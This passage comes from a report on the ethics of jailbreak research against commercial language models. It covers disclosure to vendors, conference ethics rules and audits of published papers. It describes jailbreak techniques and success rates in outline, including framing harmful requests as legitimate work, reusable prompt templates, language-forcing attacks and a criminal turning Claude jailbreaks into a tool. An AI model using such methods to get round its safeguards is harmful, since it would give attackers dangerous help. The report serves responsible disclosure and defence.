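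A stronger argument for publishing is that it puts pressure on vendors. A vendor can ignore a private email more easily than a working prompt that thousands of people are sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect some frustrated researchers to publish for this reason, and they point to an independent researcher who recently disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities in public. They present that case as a warning about what happens when vendors make legal threats or break good-faith commitments. The case shows that vendors can provoke publication, but it isn't evidence that publication gets flaws fixed sooner. Even if it does, the public is exposed until the flaws are fixed.

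Full publication also lets outsiders check the work, which is a serious reason to publish. Holding the prompts back loses some of that scrutiny. However, one or two competent teams with the prompts can check a success rate, and a public repository also gives the prompts to everyone else.

Published jailbreaking techniques can quickly become part of a product, as happened on a criminal forum described by Infosecurity Magazine. A Russian-speaking criminal posted his tutorial on jailbreaking Claude on 31 March, and another user confirmed the methods in a detailed technical reply. By 21 June the tutorial's author had returned with a tool for finding weaknesses in websites, with the jailbreaks built in. Cato Networks, the security company that followed him, reports that he said he had paid $4 for grey-market access to Claude. The case suggests that someone with a working method needs less than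 three months and very little money to package it for people who couldn't have written it. It doesn't show that criminals copy academic papers, because the same person wrote the tutorial and built the tool.

Another reason to withhold a prompt is that authors can release it later, but they can't take it back once it is published. This favours waiting when they are unsure how dangerous the prompt is.

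Withholding too much is also risky. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid way to disclose a jailbreak may be tempted to sell it on a black market. Academic credit is part of the reward, so reviewers who mark a paper down for withholding its prompts discourage responsible behaviour.

On balance, researchers should normally publish the existence of the flaw, its success rates and the names of the affected models. They should describe the method as far as the rebuilding test allows, and withhold prompts that work on dangerous subjects until those prompts stop working. Prompts that produce only mild material can be published with the paper once the vendor has had notice, provided they don't also work on dangerous requests. If a vendor ignores repeated reports of a serious jailbreak, researchers can name the vendor, publish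 the dates of the reports and have a third party confirm that the attack still works. This applies most of the pressure that publishing the attack would, without giving it to customers who would misuse it.

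## What conferences require of an ethics statement

When a team submits a paper to a conference, it has to defend its decisions about what to test, whom to tell and what to withhold. The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS and NDSS. They differ on whether authors must write an ethics statement and how early they must tell a vendor about a flaw. The rules often change from year to year.

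### Who judges a statement, and when

The fullest account of the process comes from Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). They analysed 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from the four conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, ten of whom had chaired a programme committee, a track or an ethics committee. At a conference with a research ethics committee, a paper typically goes through these steps:

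1. The programme chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper without review if it breaks the submission rules. This is called a desk rejection.
2. Reviewers read the paper and flag it if they see an ethical problem.
3. One or two members of the ethics committee read the flagged paper and send the authors questions through the submission system.
4. The committee makes a recommendation, and the programme chairs decide.

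USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy set up the first conference committees for ethics review in 2022. Interviewees linked the change partly to "Hypocrite Commits", a paper for which researchers had submitted deliberately vulnerable code to the Linux project without its consent. Conference chairs occasionally accept a controversial paper and print a statement about its ethics on the first page.

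The committee sees only the papers that reviewers flag. A reviewer who is mainly interested in the technique could pass a jailbreak paper without noticing that nobody told the vendor. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. Another had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and a second accept it.

The review also comes after the experiment. Interviewees thought that authors could often fix a missing vendor report while replying to reviewers, but that nobody could undo poor treatment of participants. For example, a jailbreak team can't do much for a labeller who has already read hundreds of answers about suicide without a warning. Some junior researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee earlier, but senior ones said that such a service had closed because few people used it.

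Hantke and colleagues recruited only people who had published at these conferences or helped run them, so they probably missed authors whose papers were rejected on ethical grounds. Those authors might describe the process less favourably.

### Why a university board may find nothing to review

A university's ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, protects the people researchers study. Under the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on such research, a human subject is roughly a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them or from identifiable private records. Sending prompts to a model normally involves neither. The people a published jailbreak might harm aren't subjects of the study, and under the regulation boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. So a board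 can correctly conclude that a jailbreak study needs no review without having considered the study's most serious risk.

An ethics review board has something to review if the team pays people to label answers, surveys users or analyses real customers' conversations, but its approval covers only that part of the study. USENIX doesn't expect boards to understand computer security research well and doesn't accept their approval as a substitute for the authors' own analysis. The template for ACM CCS 2026 calls board approval "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient". Authors should report what the board decided, or that they had no access to one, and then discuss the vendor and the public separately.

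### The USENIX Security 2026 rules, step by step

For its 2026 conference, USENIX required every paper to include an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". The chairs could reject a paper if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Authors also had to attest that they believed their research and their plans for after publication were ethical. USENIX required the published paper to include the appendix too.

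By default, the appendix contained a stakeholder analysis. Authors could use another approach if they justified it.

Authors begin with the *stakeholders*, meaning every person or organisation the research may affect, including companies, society at large and the research team. In a jailbreak study, authors can easily list the vendor but overlook the doctoral student whose account sends the prompts.

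They then describe the *impacts* on each stakeholder, treating the experiment and the publication separately. The distinction matters for jailbreaks because the experiment mostly affects the vendor and the people who read the answers, while publication can affect anyone an attacker might target. USENIX suggests using the four Menlo principles and considering both tangible harms, such as losing money or reading disturbing text, and violations of a person's rights, which can happen even if the person suffers no loss.

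Under *mitigations*, authors state what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain, so an appendix that lists only precautions is incomplete. If a vendor hasn't fixed the jailbreak, the authors should say so.

The last step is the *decision*, where authors have to explain why they went ahead with the research and, separately, why they chose to publish. They can weigh harms against benefits, ask whether the work violates anyone's rights, or do both. If the two approaches lead to different answers, they explain which they followed and why. They should also justify their assumptions, such as how likely an attacker is to rediscover the jailbreak.

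Several more specific rules apply to tests of commercial models:

- **Notice to vendors.** Authors should disclose a vulnerability as soon as they find it and say whom they told and what happened. If they haven't done so by submission and have no convincing reason, USENIX may reject the paper.
- **Live services.** Authors have to consider the cost to the provider and the effects on its other users, and explain why the test was necessary. USENIX wants them to look for alternatives, even difficult ones, and to scale the experiment down.
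- **Terms of service.** Authors who broke the terms must at least have assessed the risks and concluded that doing so was appropriate.
- **The team.** Authors should explain how they protected their own members, and junior members should have been free to make their own decisions about the risks.

In 2025 USENIX told authors who had violated terms of service to discuss their justification in the paper. In 2026 it said that a justification would help reviewers but accepted that authors might want to omit some or all of the details. This protects researchers from publishing an admission that a vendor could use against them, but makes it harder for readers to judge whether the breach was reasonable. A good compromise is to state that the study broke the vendor's policy and explain why it needed the live product, but leave out which account the team used.

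USENIX also doesn't let authors justify a procedure just by pointing out that an earlier paper used it, because circumstances and knowledge change. A 2023 jailbreak paper's argument about marginal harm, for instance, concerned much weaker models. USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then merely advise others on how to avoid it.

### What the rejection rate of over 20% counts

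Citing a message from the programme chairs, Hantke and colleagues write that mandatory ethics sections caught many authors off guard at USENIX Security 2025 and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first of its two submission rounds. They give missing sections as the main reason, so the rate does not show how many papers failed an ethical review.

*An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes a passage with the conference's figures. The conference received 2,385 submissions and administratively rejected 350 (14.7%) for not complying with its submission policies, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. The passage doesn't break the rejections down by rule, so it doesn't show how many papers lacked an ethics section.

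The two accounts are consistent. If 245 papers were more than 20% of the first round, that round had fewer than 1,225 submissions. The second round therefore had more than 1,160, of which at most about 9% were administratively rejected. The lower rate in the second round suggests that many authors had missed a new requirement and complied once they knew about it.

Unclear wording may have contributed to the rejections. A USENIX call from before the first deadline listed among its changes an extra page "to discuss" ethics and open science. A later version called the discussion mandatory. After the first round, the submission instructions listed a new requirement for a separate section on each subject. The rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of how much security research is unethical, though it is good evidence that a conference can enforce a format.

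### How the other security conferences compare

USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional for 2027 but still strongly encourages one. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects that established kinds of research will need little ethical analysis and that reviewers can concentrate on new or serious risks. Authors who don't discuss ethics adequately may have to supply more information during the review.

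Authors registering a paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy must complete an "Ethics Considerations" field. If the paper is accepted, they add an ethics section to the final version.

| Conference | Written statement | Who examines ethical concerns | When vendors should hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Compulsory appendix | Research ethics committee, then the chairs | On discovery, unless authors justify a delay |
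| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged appendix | Reviewers and chairs | No separate deadline; the call refers authors to the 2026 guidelines |
| IEEE Symposium 2027 | Compulsory form field, then a section in accepted papers | Research ethics committee, then the chairs | Preferably before submission, and by the rebuttal deadline at the latest |
| CCS 2026 | Section in the template, outside the page limit | Chairs of each subject track | As under the USENIX 2026 policy, which CCS follows |
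| NDSS | Not compulsory when Hantke and colleagues did their study | Research ethics committee, then the chairs | Authors should check the call for their year |

The clearest of these rules is the IEEE symposium's, which requires authors to notify the vendor by the rebuttal period, when they answer reviewers' questions. Authors who can't must email the chairs, who grant more time only in exceptional cases. The symposium doesn't accept papers conditionally, so reviewers can treat missing notice as a reason to reject. Authors of a rejected paper must wait a year from the original submission before resubmitting.

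The IEEE rule covers any vulnerability in a deployed system, which seems broad enough to include a jailbreak. Piao and colleagues found that many vendors exclude jailbreaks from their own programmes, but this doesn't excuse authors from reporting them. If a vendor has no channel for reports, authors can list the addresses they tried and the dates. They should leave out report numbers or names that would identify them, since the review is anonymous.

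Notifying the vendor early rarely delays a paper. Authors who submitted to the first round of USENIX Security 2027 on 25 August 2026 have until 14 January 2027 to deliver the final version. If they wrote to the vendor on the day they submitted, it will have had 142 days' notice by then, more than twice the 60-day embargo that Transluce uses. However, both USENIX and the IEEE symposium let authors post a preprint during review. Posting it effectively ends the embargo, so authors should agree on the preprint date with the vendor rather than the conference date.

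### Machine-learning and language conferences

Many jailbreak papers go to machine-learning and language conferences, which use more general formats. NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist, and several of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees wanted security conferences to adopt something similar. In 2025, ICML required a short statement on the paper's broader impact, ICLR encouraged an optional ethics statement, and the ACL conferences used a checklist on responsible research.

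None of these formats asked in 2025 whether the authors had notified a vendor. Authors could satisfy them by discussing misuse in general terms, and a reviewer might never learn that the jailbreak still worked. The conferences revise their rules often, so authors need to read the call for the year they submit. Preparing a USENIX-style analysis is sensible for any conference, because a team can shorten it to fit a checklist but can't easily work out from a checklist what it should have considered before the experiment.

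### A stakeholder analysis for an invented benchmark

Suppose a university team wants to compare how well three commercial models refuse requests for help with fraud and harassment. It has 200 requests and sends each one in plain form, under a public attack and under a new attack, which makes 1,800 prompts across the three products. It developed the new attack on open-weight models. Two paid labellers read a sample of 300 answers. A table for the appendix might look like this:

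| Stakeholder | Possible harm | Benefit | Mitigation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three vendors | Experiment: computing costs and staff time. Publication: lost customers. | They learn of a weakness | One attempt per prompt; notice to all three 60 days before the preprint; a draft for correction | An accurate figure may still cost a vendor sales |
| Businesses that use the models | Publication: attackers choose the weakest product | They can choose a safer one | Exact versions and dates; no working prompts | Attackers can read the ranking too |
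| People whom fraudsters or harassers might target | Publication: someone rebuilds the new attack | Safer products if vendors respond | Invented people in all requests; the method in outline only | A small chance that someone rebuilds it |
| The two labellers | Experiment: distressing text | Pay | A warning, short sessions, and the right to skip answers without losing pay | Some distress |
| The team and colleagues who share its access | Experiment: suspended accounts. Publication: a legal complaint. | A publication | A separate project account; advice from the research office; students can decline to take part | The vendor may suspend the whole organisation |

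The statement then needs a few sentences explaining the decision. The team could write: "We tested the live products because our conclusion compares them, including filters we could not reproduce. This broke the three usage policies. We judged the breach justified because customers have no independent figures for these risks. We publish the success rates but withhold the new prompts, because one vendor has not yet blocked them."

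Weighing harms against benefits favours publication here, since customers learn something useful and attackers gain little. Publication is harder to justify in terms of rights, because the people a fraudster might target never agreed to any extra risk, however small, and most of them won't benefit from a better choice of chatbot. The team could answer that publishing a success rate doesn't violate anyone's rights and that it has withheld the part that would make fraud easier. I think that justifies publishing the rate, but it would be a much weaker argument for publishing the prompts.

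The answer also rests on the assumption that outsiders can't rebuild the attack from the outline, so the team should report the result of its rebuilding test. If a colleague could rebuild the attack, or if it also works on weapons requests, the third row changes and the decision should change too, because the analysis is useful only if the team's findings can affect what goes into the paper.

### Whether compulsory statements produce boilerplate

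The main objection to compulsory statements is that people will write anything to meet the requirement. Two of the junior researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed said they had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write the section. One programme chair said almost everyone they had spoken to hated the requirement, mainly because of the desk rejections. A senior interviewee compared the requirement to strict password rules, which made security worse by leading people to reuse passwords. Others pointed out that the rule burdens many authors even though few submissions had ever raised serious concerns.

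Defenders of the requirement reply that a voluntary system misses the papers that need it most. One interviewee said that the worst ethical problems arise in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that ethics discussions may fall short because authors are unaware of their work's implications. More than half of the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them to reflect, and one had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. The extra page also lets authors discuss ethics without cutting their results.

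Both sides rely on a small number of interviews, and people who agree to discuss research ethics for an hour probably care about it more than most. The interviews show that the requirement led some authors to think about ethics and others to copy existing text, but not which reaction is more common.

The case for requiring an ethics statement is stronger for jailbreak papers than for security research in general. A proof about an encryption scheme may raise no ethical questions, but every test of a commercial model raises questions about the vendor's terms, the harmful answers and possible misuse of the method. Conferences can make boilerplate harder to write by asking for the dates of reports to vendors, the vendors' replies and the retest results. Authors can't copy these details from another paper, and a vendor can contradict false ones.

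## How published ethics statements hold up

Two groups of researchers have each read a large set of security papers and counted what the authors reported about ethics. Their counts are useful for judging the ethics statements in recent jailbreak papers, although neither group set out to study jailbreak research.

### 54 papers on AI agents that break into computers

Happe and Cito's *Recognition Without Mitigation* audits 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present an AI agent for penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses. In each paper, a language model chooses the steps of an attack and carries them out against a real or simulated target. The main result is the agent rather than a jailbreak, which the researchers need only if the model refuses to take part.

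The audit covers eleven dimensions. Happe and Cito took ten of them from the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of security conferences, and added one on future models.

| Dimension | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| Ethics section | 20 had a titled section, 17 discussed ethics elsewhere, 17 not at all |
| Stakeholders and benefits | 30 named at least two groups, 24 named one |
| Harms weighed against benefits | 24 mentioned both, but only 4 weighed them and stated a decision |
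| Dual use (the work helps attackers as well as defenders) | 31 mentioned it, 19 of them with a concrete example or impact |
| Future models | 9 discussed them, 2 of which foresaw more misuse |
| Protection of the experiment | 49 described at least one measure |
| Ethics board | 1 mentioned a review; 9 others might have needed one |
| New vulnerabilities | 1 paper found some and told the vendors |
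| Bypassed safeguards | 9 bypassed a model's safeguards and none reported telling the provider; 3 more chose a model with weaker safeguards |
| Release | 21 released the code, 6 printed attack prompts only, 4 restricted access for security reasons, 23 didn't say |
| Advice to defenders | 4 gave advice specific to AI attackers, 13 gave general advice |

Happe coded all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then coded the same papers from the same written instructions, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement. This is a reasonable check, although they don't report how often the codings agreed. Five of the 54 papers are from their own group, including one of the nine that bypassed safeguards, so they were also criticising their own group's work.

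Happe and Cito's main finding is that authors often recognise the danger of misuse but do little about it. Dual use was mentioned in 57% of the papers, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of concrete measure: reporting a vulnerability or a bypass, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

The resulting ratio of about four to one somewhat overstates the gap, because a passing mention counts as recognition but general advice to defenders doesn't count as a measure. If both have to be concrete, 19 papers recognised the danger and eight acted on it. If the looser standard applies to both, 57% recognised it and 33% acted on it. Either way the ratio is roughly two to one, which is still a substantial gap.

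Nearly all the researchers (91%) made their own experiments safer, for example by isolating the agent from other computers or having a person approve its commands. These precautions prevent accidents during the study, but anyone who downloads the code can remove them.

The result on bypassed safeguards is the closest to jailbreak research. Researchers got around a model's refusals in nine papers, none of which mentioned telling the company that made the model. In three other papers, researchers did tell a provider about dangerous capabilities they had seen, so it was possible to reach one. Happe and Cito think researchers in this field see a bypass as a by-product of the work that isn't worth reporting. That seems likely, and it is a reason not to apply the result to jailbreak papers, where the bypass is hard to overlook. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true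 share of such papers that mention telling the company could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

Peer review made no obvious difference. The audit included 35 published papers and 19 preprints. The preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often, though this could be chance. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so the audit can't show whether those rules work. Happe and Cito expect that authors will be able to satisfy most of the rules by describing stakeholders and possible harms, without doing anything more to prevent misuse.

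### What 1,154 security papers mention

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined a much broader set of 1,154 papers, published in 2024 at the four leading security conferences, which did not require papers to discuss ethics that year. They checked each paper for any mention of ethics, a separate ethics section, vulnerability disclosure, and practices that match the Menlo principles.

Of the 1,154 papers examined, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics. Many of these contained proofs or proposed new system designs, so the omission was often reasonable. Of the 315 that did discuss ethics, 270 had a separate section for it. Among the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with only 213 (21%) of the other 1,038. A jailbreak study without paid labellers would belong to the second group, where authors seem to have been much less in the habit of writing about ethics.

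The team found 257 papers that mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities and 159 that discussed balancing risks against benefits. Only 36 named the Menlo Report. A few papers just stated that the authors had followed ethical guidelines, without saying which ones.

These counts are approximate. Two researchers coded the first 460 papers, and a third joined them for the first 30. After that, one person coded each paper, and the lead author spot-checked 10% of the total. The team may also have missed authors who discussed ethics in unfamiliar words.

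The same team interviewed 24 security researchers, who described a lot of ethical reasoning that rarely appears in print. One had consulted network operators, lawyers and senior colleagues before scanning a large part of the internet. Several had abandoned projects because they couldn't find an acceptable way to do them, and such projects don't show up in audits of published papers.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues conclude that published papers omit much of the authors' reasoning, and suggest that limited space and a lack of incentives may be the reasons. They infer this from comparing the interviews with the papers. The interviewees didn't describe leaving such reasoning out of their own work, though one reported seeing other authors tell an ethics board as little as possible to get an easy approval.

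### How much silence shows

Both audits can count only what authors wrote down. A team may have told the vendor and not mentioned it. Let t be the share of teams that told the vendor, and m the share of those teams that say so in the paper. If nobody claims notice falsely, the chance that a team told the vendor although its paper doesn't mention it is

P(told | silent) = t(1 − m) / (1 − tm)

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all teams tell the vendor. If 90% of those teams say so in their papers, a team whose paper doesn't mention notice has about a 9% chance of having given it. If only half say so, the chance is 33%. The real reporting rate is probably high, because mentioning notice takes one sentence and makes the team look responsible. Silence is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody told the vendor. It is much weaker evidence that the team didn't think about ethics,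 since that thinking takes more space to describe and few papers describe it well.

### Recent jailbreak statements

In a useful ethics statement for a jailbreak paper, the authors explain whom they told and when, what response they received, what they withheld, and why they think publication is justified.

Two of the four studies below were discussed earlier. Owiredu-Ashley ran 15 conversations with three commercial models, and Luo and Han compared combinations of defences using 19 attacks that were already public. The other two studies are new to this report. Wang, Li and colleagues built a tool that combines elements of known attacks (*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, 2026). Addagada tested an attack published by others on two Google models, with the answers in four languages (*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, 2026).

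| Question | Owiredu-Ashley | Wang and colleagues | Luo and Han | Addagada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did they tell? | Nobody | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic | Providers "including" OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, LMSYS and Meta | Not stated |
| When? | Does not apply | 21 January 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| What came back? | Does not apply | No replies reported; the process was "ongoing" | Not stated | Not stated |
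| What did they withhold? | The exact prompts and the descriptions of two requests | The forbidden questions inside their prompt templates; the answers are encrypted | The harmful answers | The harmful answers |
| Why publish? | The techniques are already known, and the tools help with defence | Defenders need to understand how combined attacks get past filters | Developers can find remaining risks and build safer systems | The attack is public, and one of the findings discourages attackers |

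None of the four describes a vendor's reply or a retest. Rivasseau's dated log of his reports to three companies is more informative on both.

### Whether a known technique needs reporting

Owiredu-Ashley writes that he told no vendor about his jailbreaks because he had found "no novel technical vulnerability". The jailbreaks presented forbidden requests as legitimate work, a technique that earlier papers had documented. He deserves credit for stating his reason openly, because readers can then judge it.

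There is a case for not reporting this kind of jailbreak to the vendors. They surely know that it exists, and telling them again would waste their time. Their public programmes also exclude most ordinary jailbreaks.

But a vendor may know about a technique without knowing that it still works on the current product. SQL injection, which sends commands to a website's database through an ordinary form, has been public knowledge since the 1990s, but a researcher who finds that a bank's website is vulnerable to it still tells the bank. Similarly, Anthropic might have believed that its training had dealt with these framings. It would probably have wanted to know that Claude Opus 4.6 complied fully with two of the five requests in this study at the first attempt.

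The reason also fits poorly with his decision to withhold the exact prompts because they could give attackers "operational uplift". A well-written version of an old trick can help an attacker without being new to science, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But whether a vendor needs to hear about a jailbreak depends on how much it could help an attacker, and novelty is a poor guide to that. Prompts useful enough to be kept from attackers are worth sending to the three companies whose models they defeat.

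Owiredu-Ashley could have better defended his decision not to contact the vendors by saying that the answers were too mild to justify a formal report. The four successful jailbreaks produced two fake academic abstracts, a phishing email and a program for flooding a website with traffic. Older or uncensored models can probably do most of this, so the added danger was small. His decision did little harm, but the reason he gave would also excuse silence about a familiar technique that unlocked instructions for a weapon.

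Withholding material may not have protected much either. No model answered the two requests he left undescribed. He also lists the attacker model he trained to write jailbreak prompts among the tools he is releasing. Anyone who obtains that model can generate new prompts without seeing his.

### Notice to vendors followed by a public release

Wang and colleagues answer the first two questions best. They name four companies and a date, and say they sent each company a technical report. Any of the four could contradict them if this were untrue.

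Their release is harder to defend. They published a library of prompt templates and the code that produces new ones, and they describe the library as "desensitized" because a placeholder replaces each forbidden question. An attacker who already has a question needs only the wording around it that gets the model to answer, and the templates supply that wording. The redaction makes the library less unpleasant to read but hardly less useful for misuse.

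The timing makes this worse, because the team was still discussing the findings with the vendors when it submitted the paper, and it doesn't report that any of them had fixed the problem. The team also couldn't argue that the method adds little to what attackers already have, because it reports a success rate of about 36% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2% for the best of the older methods it tried. The models were fairly old, which limits the harm, but the team designed the tool to adapt as models change.

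Wang and colleagues justify the release on the grounds that defenders need to see the patterns that get past their filters. The four vendors could have received the templates privately, along with any business that runs its own filter and asked for them. The team also cites the open-science policy of ACM CCS, the conference whose rules it was following. Reproducibility is a real benefit, but the team could have given reviewers the templates under the same protection as the models' answers, which it put in an encrypted archive with a password for reviewers only. (That arrangement has its own weakness. The archive is in a public repository, so if the password ever leaks, everyone who kept a copy can open it.)

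The team also claims "strict adherence to providers' Terms of Service". This is doubtful, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid jailbreaking without their agreement, and the paper doesn't mention one. The researchers may have meant only that they paid for ordinary access rather than stealing it. A frank sentence explaining why the study justified breaking the terms would have been more convincing.

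### Names without dates, and a "posture"

Luo and Han write that they "responsibly disclose" their findings to five named organisations and other relevant providers. The present tense makes it unclear whether they had already done so or were planning to. Without dates, readers also can't tell how much time the companies had to respond.

The omission matters less in this case because Luo and Han used public attacks to find out which defences work well together, so they had no new method to report. The vendors might still want to know which old attacks remain effective. SeqBreak, for example, succeeded within 36 attempts on 60% of the requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The paper could have fixed the omission by adding a sentence with the date of the emails.

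Addagada had more to disclose to a vendor. Adversa AI, which introduced the attack he used, had reported success rates of at most 24% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Addagada measured 80% to 90% on general harmful requests to the two Gemini models and 97% to 100% on requests about financial crime. He warns that the comparison with OpenAI is only indicative, because the two studies used different judges and requests. Even so, a company should hear about a public attack that works nearly every time on its product.

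His only statement about notifying vendors is "We follow a responsible-disclosure posture for the affected model providers." He tested only Google's products, so he could have named Google as the recipient. The sentence could be true whether he sent Google a full report in August, planned to send one later, or never contacted anyone.

He argues that his findings make the attack less valuable to criminals, because it was usually less successful when the answer was forced into another language. On one model, the success rate for financial crime fell from 100% in English to 33% in Arabic. This is a fair point about the language result, but an attacker can also learn from the paper that the English version works extremely well on Gemini and that financial crime is the most promising subject. He doesn't weigh the harm of publishing that information in his ethics statement, which discusses only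 the reassuring results.

### What a reviewer can check

Reviewers of ethics statements mostly depend on what authors choose to tell them, but in jailbreak papers outsiders can check several of the most important claims. One researcher who spoke to Sri Ramulu and colleagues took a view that is too pessimistic for these papers, that reviewers can't determine whether authors did the research ethically, only whether "they address the ethics issues in their write-up".

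| Claim | Who could check it? |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues told four vendors on 21 January 2026 | Each vendor, by searching its messages for that day |
| Wang and colleagues kept to the terms of service | Anyone can read the terms, but only the vendors and the team know about any special permission |
| Owiredu-Ashley's repository doesn't contain the attack prompts | Anyone who looks through it |
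| Addagada used an attack that was already public | Anyone who finds the earlier paper |
| Luo and Han told five named organisations | The organisations, though a search without a date takes longer |
| Luo and Han shared no harmful answers outside the team | Nobody outside the team |
| Owiredu-Ashley stored the answers securely | Nobody outside the project |
| Addagada follows a "responsible-disclosure posture" | Nobody, because he doesn't say what he did |

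Of the last three claims, Luo and Han's about sharing and Owiredu-Ashley's about storage are specific, and would be false if someone had posted the answers on a forum. Readers have to take them on trust because the facts are private. Addagada's claim is so vague that hardly any fact about his conduct could show it to be false, so it gives readers no reason for confidence.

Private claims still have some value because most researchers are honest and a false statement in a paper can damage a career. Authors can make such claims easier to believe by being precise. They commit themselves to more by writing "Two of us had access to the answers, which we will delete on 1 June" than by writing "we stored the data securely".

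An ethics statement that names the vendor and gives the date of the report is useful even if no reviewer ever contacts the vendor, because authors know that one email could expose a lie and are unlikely to risk it. The vendor's silence after publication is only weak further evidence that the claim is true, since companies have little reason to read every paper that mentions them.

Checking ethics statements can expose clear ones to more criticism than vague ones. Owiredu-Ashley stated clearly that he told nobody, and received a page of criticism for it. Addagada's vague sentence gives a critic much less to criticize. If reviewers accept "responsible disclosure" as an answer but question authors who admit they gave no notice, authors will learn to be vague. Reviewers can avoid this by treating a claim of notice without a recipient or a date as if the authors had left the question blank.

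### What a sufficient statement contains

Happe and Cito want conferences to ask less about who could be harmed and more about what concrete steps the authors took and what harm remains. For a jailbreak paper, a few sentences can do this. Suppose a team has found a jailbreak that works on two products, and one vendor has fixed it. The team might write:

> We reported the jailbreak to both vendors on 3 March through their safety addresses. The first replied on 9 March and deployed a filter on 20 April. When we retested its product on 24 April, the jailbreak failed on all 50 requests. The second has not replied to three messages, and the jailbreak still works on its product. We are withholding the prompts and the harmful answers. We will retest on 1 September before deciding whether to release the prompts. We publish the success rates because customers of both products rely on their safeguards.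 A skilled attacker might rebuild the method from our description, but we think the benefit to customers justifies that risk.

In the real statement, the team would name the two vendors. Most sentences make a claim that a vendor, a reviewer or a later reader could disprove if it were false. The last sentence is a judgment that others can dispute, which is better than leaving them to guess how the team reached its decision.

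The team could add a sentence about stronger models, a topic on Happe and Cito's checklist for authors. Only two of the 54 papers in their audit acknowledged that better models would make the work easier to misuse. The team could say whether it plans to test the model's next version and what result would make it withhold more.

The amount of detail should depend on the findings. For a defence study like Luo and Han's, it would be enough to say that every attack was already public and that the authors emailed their results to five organisations on a given date. A team whose jailbreak produced only mild answers could reasonably say that it told nobody and explain why. A team with a new method that works on most commercial models needs to answer all five questions in full, including the uncomfortable ones about vendors that haven't replied and attacks that still work.
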